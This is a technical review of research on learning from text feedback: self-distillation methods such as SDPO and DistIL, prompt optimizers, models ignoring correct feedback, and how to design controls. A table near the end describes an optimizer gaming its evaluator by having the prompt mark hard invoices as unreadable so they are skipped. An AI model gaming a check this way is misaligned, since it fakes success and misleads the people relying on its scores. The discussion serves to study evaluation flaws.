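SDPO differs from GRPO in learning from feedback and in assigning credit to individual tokens. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the feedback and the token-level credit seem to contribute.

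They also varied what the self-teacher could read. A "correct answer" here is another passing attempt by the student at the same problem, so none is available when every attempt fails.

| Self-teacher's context | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error report | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct answer | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error report and correct answer | 42.5% | 48.3% |
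| Both, plus the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With the error report alone, the student scored slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained for 80 steps and these runs lasted 60. The large gain came from combining the error report with correct answers from the group. In the paper's standard template, the self-teacher usually reads only one of the two, a correct answer if the group has one and the error report if it doesn't. So the error report may be useful mainly because it provides a training signal when GRPO has none.

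Showing the self-teacher the failed attempt made the results worse. The self-teacher tended to repeat the mistake, and the student it trained explored less. When the self-teacher wrote its own answer, the answer produced the same evaluator output as the failed attempt 30% of the time if it had seen the attempt, compared with 10% if it hadn't. This is surprising because feedback such as an error message about line 12 refers to the attempt. During training, however, the self-teacher goes through the student's answer anyway, so it has every earlier token when it judges the next one.

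### Training on the corrected answer

SDPO uses feedback to grade the tokens of the first answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* instead has the model write a second answer after reading a critique. It then trains the model to write that second answer when it has only the question. This method, RLTF-SD, also uses rewards:

advantage = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

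The choice of average can determine whether the model learns from good corrections. Suppose 25% of the first answers are correct and, after critiques, all of the second answers are. Subtracting the second answers' average from each second answer's score would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from the corrections. Subtracting the first answers' average would give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The second answer comes from a model with extra context, so it is not typical of what the student would write. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. That ratio is a product over all the tokens, so a ratio of 1.05 at each of 300 tokens gives a factor of over two million. Leaving the correction out introduced some bias but worked better than several versions that kept it.

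The paper's other method, RLTF-FM, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the answer. For call A, the model would predict "a row is missing after the page break" from the invoice and its own list. It never has to copy a correction, but it can only predict the critique by learning what was wrong. This is most useful when success is rare. If 1% of attempts pass, only about one in a hundred gets a passing score, but each of the other 99 still comes with a critique to predict.

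The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering each question once, without feedback at test time. GRPO with critiques also trained on second answers, but treated each critique only as part of the conversation.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
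| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Putting critiques in the conversation did little to improve first answers, except on Binary Matrix. The new methods improved results greatly on puzzles and modestly in mathematics. RLTF-SD did worse on both tasks the researchers tried when they replaced the critiques with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect", so its gains didn't come only from having a second attempt.

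But the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the student. Its critiques could pass on puzzle-solving methods that the student would not have found from an error report. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained directly on the critic's solutions, so it doesn't show how much the critiques added to ordinary teaching by a stronger model.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines both ideas for agents. It found that giving the self-teacher the environment's feedback was not enough, and it also trained the agent to predict the environment's responses. Each kind of training improved the other.

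### A better teacher can make a worse student

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that self-distillation can be unsafe even when the self-teacher gets a higher reward than the student. The proof uses a student with a reward of 0.275 and a self-teacher with a reward of 0.325. The example below has the same form but a wider gap between the two rewards.

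| Answer | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | Change with SDPO's loss | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.273 | +0.55 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | −1.003 | −0.74 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | +0.730 | +0.19 |
| Expected reward | | 0.425 | 0.605 | −0.228 | +0.18 |

The last two columns show rates of change per unit of step size, for very small steps. The steps follow the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the weights. SDPO's loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), and a natural-gradient step on it changes each probability by

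−step size × p × ( log(p/q) − KL(p ‖ q) )

In this example the divergence is 2.980. For the bad answer, log(0.20/0.39) is −0.668, so the rate is −0.20 × (−0.668 − 2.980) = +0.730. With a step size of 0.01, the bad answer's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.207, and the student's expected reward falls from 0.425 to about 0.423.

The student puts far too much probability on the mediocre answer, and the step rightly takes some of it away. The question is where that probability goes. The step multiplies the excellent answer's probability by about 1.055 and the bad answer's by about 1.036, so the excellent answer grows faster in proportion. But the bad answer starts four times as large and therefore receives most of the probability. In general, the step raises the reward only if the answers the student overuses, relative to the self-teacher, tend to be the poor ones:

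change in reward ≈ −step size × covariance of reward and log(p/q), over the student's answers

Here the covariance is +0.228. The mediocre answer is overused, but it is still better than the student's average.

If the self-teacher stayed fixed and the student kept taking such steps, the student's reward would fall to about 0.375, then recover and eventually approach 0.605. The proof therefore concerns the student's reward during training, not the reward it eventually approaches. This matters in practice because SDPO's self-teacher changes with every attempt, so the student may never fully match any one version of it.

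The proposed remedy, DistIL, uses forward cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ q(token) × log p(token)

A natural-gradient step on this loss moves the student in a straight line toward the self-teacher. Each probability changes by the step size times q − p, so the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.605 − 0.425 = 0.18. A small step therefore helps whenever the self-teacher has a higher expected reward, provided the model can represent the change and the step doesn't alter which earlier text the student writes. This loss needs only samples from the teacher, so the teacher could be a person or a model whose probabilities aren't available.

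### Credit for early tokens

An early token can also lead the student to a point in the answer where it disagrees with the self-teacher. SDPO's gradient compares the two at each position but treats the preceding text as given, so it assigns the early token no credit or blame for its effect on later disagreement.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad illustrate this with a student that makes two choices. It first picks a, b or c, each with probability 1/3, and earns a reward of 1 for picking b. The self-teacher makes the first choice with the same probabilities and differs from the student only after a, in a way the student can't fully copy. SDPO's kind of gradient therefore leaves the first choice unchanged, and the average reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient makes the student pick a less often because a leads to disagreement with the self-teacher. The probability of a falls to 1/5 and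 b and c rise to 2/5 each, which raises the average reward to 2/5.

This shows that the missing term can matter, but it doesn't always help, because disagreement with the self-teacher is only a stand-in for reward. If the reward had been for picking a, the full gradient would have lowered the reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

DistIL adds the missing term by passing disagreement at later tokens back to earlier ones. The table shows its results for Qwen3-8B, except for the last row, which is for Qwen3-4B. Each science score is the best average over four subjects within five hours of training.

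| Task | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, after training on very hard problems | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |

The training set for the mathematics test had 738 problems that the untrained model never solved, so it had no successes to learn from. Training with GRPO left the model's scores unchanged, while the self-teachers could still learn from the reference solutions in their context.

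The evidence on the early-token term is mixed. In materials science, DistIL did better with it than without it, but Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar full gradient for SDPO and found no measurable gain. On AIME 2025, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) scored 51.5% when trained with a loss that has the same gradient as forward cross-entropy. That is only 1.9 points above SDPO and 3.8 below DistIL, so the direction of the loss probably doesn't fully explain DistIL's lead.

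### Problems the model has not practiced

SDPO's coding result does not measure accuracy on new problems. The model trained on every problem using half of its tests, and its final score came from the same problems with all their tests. DistIL's coding experiment used the same setup. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead divided the problems into two equal sets, one for training and one for testing. They ran each method four times for 200 steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on problems the model had not trained on.

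| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, when the original comparison ended. With the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. SDPO's programs also passed most of the hidden tests for the training problems, so it had learned real solutions to them, but not much that transferred to other problems.

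The training set had only about 65 problems. If the batches contained 32 problems, as in the original setup, each problem came up roughly 100 times. A larger set would make solutions harder to memorize and might suit SDPO better, but GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones.

Adhinarta and colleagues found similar losses across subjects. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% on new chemistry questions with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But its average on the other subjects and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO lowered the average on other tasks in four of the five cases, all except training on tool use. In an earlier test by Hübotter and colleagues, training on coding weakened general skills, such as following instructions, slightly less with SDPO than with GRPO, so the damage seems to depend on the training task, the length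 of training and what the test measures.

These losses are consistent with DistIL's objection that moving toward the self-teacher need not raise reward. Adhinarta and colleagues found that, on Qwen3 models, self-distillation gradients were less aligned than GRPO's with the gradient that would raise reward on new problems, and often pointed away from it. This test favors GRPO because GRPO's gradient estimates the reward gradient.

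*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) replaced one token at a random position in an answer by Qwen3-1.7B with the token its self-teacher preferred. This turned a wrong final answer into a right one in 8.6% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 8.0%. Some of these changes in correctness were probably due to chance, since a model can finish the same answer in different ways. Still, the self-teacher's preference was a poor guide to which single-token replacements would help.

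### Losing doubts and alternatives

SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning. In one chemistry example, GRPO's answer was 5,549 tokens long and contained the word "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO's correct answer was 764 tokens long.

But a self-teacher that has been given the solution doesn't need to express uncertainty. The student doesn't have the solution, so it may need to question a step and go back. If it learns to copy the self-teacher's confidence, it can stop checking its steps even though it still lacks the solution that made checking unnecessary. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) attributes part of the decline in reasoning to this loss of expressed uncertainty.

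The damage can also compound, because a self-teacher that shares the student's new weights becomes more confident as the student does. In that study, freezing the self-teacher worked better than updating it slowly. SDPO's coding experiments had slightly favored slow updates, with a best accuracy of 49.3% compared with 48.8% for a frozen self-teacher. But they also showed the danger of unrestricted updates, which reached only 36.1% before training broke down.

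Long mathematical reasoning has been especially difficult. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a related method, and reports that answers became shorter, predictions less certain and validation scores lower. The first two changes appeared within 150 to 200 steps. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO's score on mathematics fell to zero within 20 steps when training began from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

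Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with 100 actions and two equally good regions. The student slightly favors one region at first, so it produces more correct examples there. Those examples go into the self-teacher's context, making the self-teacher favor that region even more. The student ends up using only that region, while GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model keeps both. In coding runs by Adhinarta and colleagues, students trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct solutions per problem than those trained with GRPO.

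One response is to use self-distillation only where rewards give no signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the self-teacher for groups in which every attempt failed and GRPO for the rest. Early in training, when such groups were common, scores rose faster than with GRPO, and final accuracy was higher than with SDPO alone. In materials science and physics, about 90% to 96% of samples went to GRPO, so the self-teacher had a fairly small role.

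### Choosing what the self-teacher reads

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback, a reference solution and a critique that follows the student's own reasoning step by step. Training with the critique gave accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution may take a different route from the student's, so the self-teacher can disagree with steps that were fine. The critique changed the self-teacher's predictions mainly where the reasoning failed. The student here has to learn something it can use on other problems, which is why this ordering differs from the theoretical one, in which the full solution ends the search at once.

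An engineer can also test a context before training. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) measured how much better the self-teacher was than the student at the start of training, on LiveCodeBench problems with six kinds of context. For Qwen3-8B, this gap accounted for about 95% of the variation in how much the student later improved. The student gained about 1.5 points for each point of the initial gap, while Olmo-3-7B gained 0.66. The gap can therefore rank contexts for one model, but predicting the size of the gain requires a few training runs.

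Even the ranking has exceptions. In the SDPO experiment on types of feedback, a correct answer alone and a correct answer with error reports gave almost equally accurate self-teachers (42.4% and 42.5%), but their students finished nearly six points apart. A self-teacher's average accuracy doesn't show how often it gets useful feedback when every attempt has failed.

A self-teacher can differ from the student in more than the feedback it sees. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), OPSD gives a frozen self-teacher a reference solution, whereas SDPO uses feedback from running the answer. In the OPSD experiments that Adhinarta and colleagues reexamined, the self-teacher also used Qwen3's thinking mode, which makes the model reason at length, but the student did not. Removing the reference solution barely changed the self-teacher's predictions, and most of the gain came from teaching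 the student to imitate thinking mode. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) gave the self-teacher a reference solution to an unrelated problem. In one condition, removing even this unrelated solution lowered a small model's accuracy from 41.8% to 37.8%.

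## Whether optimizers use what the feedback says

Suppose the optimizer for the invoice system reads "a row is missing after the page break", adds "work carefully and list every row" to prompt A, and accuracy goes up. It might have added the same sentence after reading only "wrong", after reading a complaint about a different invoice, or after just being asked for a better prompt. Only comparing these cases can show whether the remark about the page break made any difference.

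### Training on wrong answers

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They tested the idea behind methods such as TextGrad, that text feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. They call this the gradient hypothesis. Their version of such a method calls a language model three times, first to compare some answers with the correct ones and describe how the answers should change, then to work out how the prompt should change, and finally to rewrite the prompt.

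A neural network trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers. If text feedback worked like a gradient, damaging it should do similar harm. Melcer and colleagues compared the three-call method with these alternatives:

- In the one-step version, a single call reads the answers and labels and writes the new prompt directly.
- With wrong labels, the optimizer receives a false "correct answer", such as the next option in a multiple-choice question.
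- With missing labels, it sees the model's answers but no correct ones.
- In prompt-only optimization, it sees no examples at all. It either rephrases the prompt or follows a general request to improve it.

The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, and two tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard: Web of Lies, in which the model works out who is telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic, in which it calculates with made-up operators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled every role. Each run revised the prompt ten times, using three examples per revision. Each setting had 30 unvalidated runs, which kept every new prompt, but only five validated runs, because these cost more. Validated runs generated three candidate prompts at a time and accepted the best only if it beat the current prompt on separate questions.

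Wrong labels caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons. Missing labels hurt performance only in the unvalidated runs on Web of Lies. Those were also the only runs where the three-call method beat the one-step version, and on Multistep Arithmetic the one-step version may have been better.

Rephrasing the prompt didn't help, but a general request to improve it raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic without any examples. The three-call method with correct labels beat this request on Multistep Arithmetic and, in the unvalidated runs, on Web of Lies. A p-value in the paper's appendix suggests that it also did better on GPQA. So the examples helped, though it apparently mattered little whether their labels were correct.

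However, a comparison that finds no significant loss may have missed a real one. With 30 runs per setting, a comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between runs). With five runs, the chance was 12%, so the validated comparisons provide almost no evidence either way. This gap matters because GEPA and most other practical optimizers test their revisions.

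Melcer and colleagues also ran the three-call method for 100 revisions on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas a neural network would probably have memorized the answers. When the labels were wrong, the revised prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce them either.

### A false explanation that helped

Melcer and colleagues think the gains came mostly from general instructions, such as to reason step by step, stay within the length limit or avoid answering "unknown" too readily. This could explain the odd result on Web of Lies. A random label such as "yes, no, yes" still contradicts an answer of "unknown, unknown, unknown", so an optimizer can learn much the same lesson from it as from the right label, whereas nothing contradicts the answer when there is no label.

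One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a variant in which a language model judged the answers. In one batch, every answer was "unknown". The critic's feedback described all three people in one puzzle as truthful, although the puzzle didn't determine whether one of them was. The feedback also included the claim that these puzzles always have definite answers, and the optimizer added an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that only the section with this instruction mattered.

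The claim was false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the right answer. Feedback based on the true labels usually led to softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". That advice was more accurate, but the model still often gave up early.

In tests of the same variant, validated runs with five candidates per revision beat unvalidated runs, but validated runs with one candidate did not detectably do so. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from trying more prompts, and less from rejecting bad ones.

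### When a comment names the fault

The correct answer to one science question helps little with the next, unlike a comment that identifies a recurring fault. Melcer and colleagues didn't test coding or tool use, where feedback often identifies such faults. Their result shows that optimizers can work without correct labels on some tasks, but not that they would fail to use a good diagnosis.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found a case where the content of the feedback clearly mattered. Five models revised single answers to 30 tasks that require specialized knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. A rubric listed the requirements for each answer. The table shows the share of initially failed requirements that the best later answer met.

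| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

The critique written without the rubric helped no more than trying again. With the critique written using the rubric, the model fixed twice as many unmet requirements, so neither extra attempts nor the mere presence of a critique can explain the gain. The same rubric determined the final score, so the critic could tell the model what it would be graded on. The experiment therefore fairly represents feedback from a customer who knows what the reply should contain, but not from a critic who has to work it out.

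The value of a detailed report also depends on how well the model can find its errors without one. In the coding tasks, when DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash were told only that their programs had failed, their success rates changed by at most 3.3 points compared with independent attempts. The same feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points, because Sonnet could often find the error from its own code.

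Results with compiler messages seem to be strong evidence that specific feedback helps. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5's success rate in ABAP, a programming language for SAP's business software, rose from 19.28% to 77.1% over five rounds of compiler feedback. But GPT-5 would probably have solved some tasks in five more attempts even without the messages, so they probably account for only part of the rise.

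Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much retrying contributes to improvement. They tested 13 open models, each both as a student that answers problems and as a teacher that comments on wrong answers. Students had up to ten attempts. The table gives the average accuracy after the last attempt, with the gain over the first in parentheses.

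| Task | Retrying without comments | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) |
| Linguini (linguistics puzzles) | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

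Retrying alone produced roughly half the gain that students made with their best teacher. This comparison slightly favors feedback because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. Comments from the same model added much less. On the linguistics puzzles, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether these comments improved final accuracy.

Differences between students accounted for at least 77% of the variation in gains on each task, while differences between teachers accounted for at most about 12%. Teachers mattered more when they had information the students lacked. In a separate test on the linguistics puzzles, giving teachers the correct answers raised the students' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3%, even though the teachers were told not to reveal them.

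A longer comment can also be worse feedback than a reliable score. On the OmniMath benchmark in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 reached 82.8% when its only feedback was whether its answers were correct, but 74.5% with written feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini.

### Good feedback that doesn't work

Models sometimes don't follow feedback even when it is specific and correct. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The model being tested could then try again, up to ten times.

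Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback, a gap of roughly five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA, the gap was 3–8%.

The content of the feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answers were wrong. GPQA is a less demanding test of whether a model understands an explanation, because its questions have four options and a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right within four attempts. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after learning that those options were wrong.

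Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the failures that remained for two versions of Claude 3.7. Across four question sets, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the solver didn't apply clear and correct feedback. Most of the others came from poor feedback. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications.

The researchers also looked for causes of the resistance. They found that it had little connection to the number of reasoning steps a problem needs or to how familiar its subject was likely to be from training. Resistance also occurred on different questions for different models, so a few unusually hard questions can't explain the results.

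Confidence did predict resistance. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

H is zero if every sample gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. Models improved very little on questions with low entropy and much more on those with high entropy. However, the paper describes sampling these answers after the model has read the feedback. A model that resists the feedback and keeps repeating its mistake would then have low entropy, so low entropy may partly be a measure of resistance rather than its cause.

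Asking the models whether they understood the feedback didn't help predict when they would resist it. They answered that they did more than 95% of the time, even when their next answer didn't use it. Blocking earlier wrong answers raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. In that test, the solver generated 25 answers and chose among those it hadn't already tried.

Newer models have the same problem on other tasks. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models had limited success using a teacher's comments over several turns. Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Yen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 22% of 842 revisions satisfied none of the feedback, 34% some of it, and 44% all of it. On tasks with many requirements, even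 revisions that satisfied all the feedback often failed because they broke something that had been right.

The failures vary a lot between models. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an unchanged program. These studies used different tasks from the original experiment, so they don't show whether the gap on AIME has narrowed.

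### Comments from users

Users rarely give ideal feedback. They may write only "that's wrong", or complain about something that matters only to them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such comments help a model fix its answer. They took good answers from OpenAI's o3, inserted a single error into each, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, and generated short comments in the style of a hurried user. They also collected real comments from conversations, keeping only those that would apply to anyone asking the same question.

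A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer with and without the comment. The table shows how often they fixed the problem.

| Answers | Large, without | Large, with | Small, without | Small, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, hard prompts | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Inserted errors, hard prompts and creative writing | 77.1% | 96.9% | 40.4% | 76.7% |
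| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text also gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the small model on inserted errors, but these figures match neither of its tables. The figures for the hard prompts are the most reliable. A manual check of the creative writing found that 41% of the altered answers were still acceptable, so they had no real error to fix.

The figures for real conversations are much less certain. A language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's comment, and its agreement with a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on inserted errors. Real comments can also be mistaken, and a revision written with access to the comment has an obvious advantage on a test of whether it deals with that comment.

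On a smaller sample of hard prompts, the small model fixed 59.5% of the errors when told only that the answer was wrong and 65.9% when also given a description of the problem, compared with 80.8% for comments that gave the fix. About a third of the total gain therefore came from learning that there was an error, and nearly half came from being told how to fix it. The same breakdown would be unreliable for the large model, because its results for comments that didn't give the fix differ between the main text and the appendix.

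An evaluation can miss the benefit of comments if the evaluator doesn't notice the corrections. When a stronger Gemini model compared the large model's two revisions directly, it more often preferred the one written without feedback, even though that one fixed fewer errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comments led to more changes in content, while revisions without comments more often changed the style.

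### More reliable or more capable

Melcer and colleagues' explanation implies that optimization mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Kim and colleagues call this elicitation, as opposed to expansion, in which a new harness lets the system solve tasks it could not solve before. They tell the two apart by giving each harness many attempts.

Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a harness attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

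pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. The researchers average pass@k over all tasks.

A system can improve in one of these two ways while getting worse in the other. Suppose the original invoice system reads each of two invoices correctly 10% of the time, and the optimized one always reads the first correctly and never the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%, but the share of invoices read correctly at least once in 64 attempts at each invoice falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

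Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared optimized harnesses with larger models. In predicting criminal charges, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness beat the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness by 16 points on a single attempt. The larger model took the lead at 11 attempts, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the cases, compared with 56% for the smaller one.

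On hard HotpotQA questions, two optimized harnesses solved at most one more question in 128 attempts than the original harness. Focusing the optimization on hard questions made success more frequent but didn't increase the number solved. AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated applications, gave better evidence that optimization can expand the set of tasks a system can solve. The share of hard tasks solved at least once rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. In a task like this, a better harness can fetch information that the original didn't retrieve, whereas in text classification it can only rearrange the information it already has.

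The original system may be able to do a task even if all its recorded attempts failed. If its true success rate is 1%, there is a 53% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. Scoring can also make a change of format look like a new ability. When HotpotQA answers had to match the reference exactly, Qwen3-32B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, partly because it gave correct answers in full sentences. When Kim and colleagues changed the scoring to accept these answers, the larger model scored higher.

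An optimizer may have used the feedback even if its changes only elicit an ability the model already had. For example, a rule about page breaks could make call A reliable on invoices it had sometimes read correctly, and the optimizer might never have written that rule without the right comment. Pass@k only measures what the new harness can do, so finding out why it improved requires changing the feedback.

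Poor results on a set of banking questions suggest that the optimized classification harness did pick up something specific from its training tasks. One of its prompts allowed several labels per answer, which suits criminal cases with several charges. The harness also chose this prompt for the banking questions, which each needed exactly one label. The share of these questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts was 11 percentage points lower than with the original harness.

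### Controls for the invoice system

A study of whether the remark about the page break helps would need several versions of the same search:

| Feedback | What the optimizer reads | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "A row is missing after the page break" | |
| Score only | "Wrong" | Whether detail adds anything to knowing about the failure |
| Shuffled | A true comment about another invoice | Whether any comment of that length and style would do |
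| False | "A row with a blank quantity is missing" | Whether the optimizer acts on the diagnosis |
| None | Only the current prompt | How much the model can improve the prompt without evidence |

Every version should have the same number of revisions, candidates and test runs, and the same token budget, including the tokens for writing comments. If a stronger model writes the comments, it should also write some without seeing the correct answer, like Yen and colleagues' critic without the rubric. Without that comparison, the optimizer may be benefiting from the stronger model's general knowledge.

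The gain from retrying has to be measured separately for each model. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much a model gained from independent retries and how much it gained from revising with feedback.

If false feedback doesn't lower accuracy when there is an acceptance test, the optimizer may have ignored the false diagnosis, or it may have followed it and had the bad edits rejected. Recording and scoring every proposed prompt, including the rejected ones, would distinguish these cases.

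Comparing early and late rounds of one search isn't enough to show that an optimizer uses feedback, because its edits can be small in later rounds even without that feedback. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimizer changed an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections in its first round and 1.3 in later rounds, when it received a report of which examples its last edit had fixed or broken. In a separate test, however, an optimizer without the report changed only 1.6 sections in the second round, compared with 2.0 for one that had it. The report reduced the number of examples whose result changed in each round from 5.2 to 3.1, but there was no evidence that it improved accuracy.

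Ideally, a comparison changes only one thing at a time. *OPERA* (2026), a study of language models that run optical experiments, gave the models either a score alone or the same score plus a further measurement. It tested each kind of feedback with each of two kinds of instructions and kept the harness fixed. This design can separate the effect of the extra measurement from the effect of the instructions.

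The number of runs in a comparison matters as much as its design. Melcer and colleagues needed 30 runs per setting for a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 120 runs per setting, while most comparisons of feedback in this field use one to five.

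## Evaluators that are wrong, gamed or tampered with

More runs make a comparison more reliable only if the evaluator's errors cancel out, and many real errors don't. HELiX's guarantee, for example, allows for mistakes as long as they don't consistently favor a false explanation.

| Problem | Example with invoices | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The evaluator occasionally misreads a total | Yes, if the errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the verdicts |
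| Systematic bias | The evaluator always compares totals with the amount before tax | No |
| Exploitation by the optimizer | The evaluator skips unreadable invoices, so the new prompt reports every difficult invoice as unreadable | No, and a longer search gives more chances to find such a flaw |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone alters the feedback so that overcharges count as correct | No, if that person can also alter the new data |

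### Random errors

Suppose an evaluator judges each reply right or wrong and flips its verdict at random with probability f. A prompt that really succeeds with probability p then appears to succeed with probability

f + (1 − 2f) × p

The flips multiply the difference between any two prompts' measured success rates by 1 − 2f. The table shows the effect on two prompts with true success rates of 80% and 70%. The last column shows the factor by which the number of runs must increase to detect the difference as reliably as without flips.

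| Flipped verdicts | Better prompt appears to score | Worse prompt appears to score | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 1× |
| 20% | 68% | 62% | 3.4× |
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 33× |
| 60% | 44% | 46% | The worse prompt wins |

With 60% of verdicts flipped, extra runs only make the optimizer more confident in the wrong choice.

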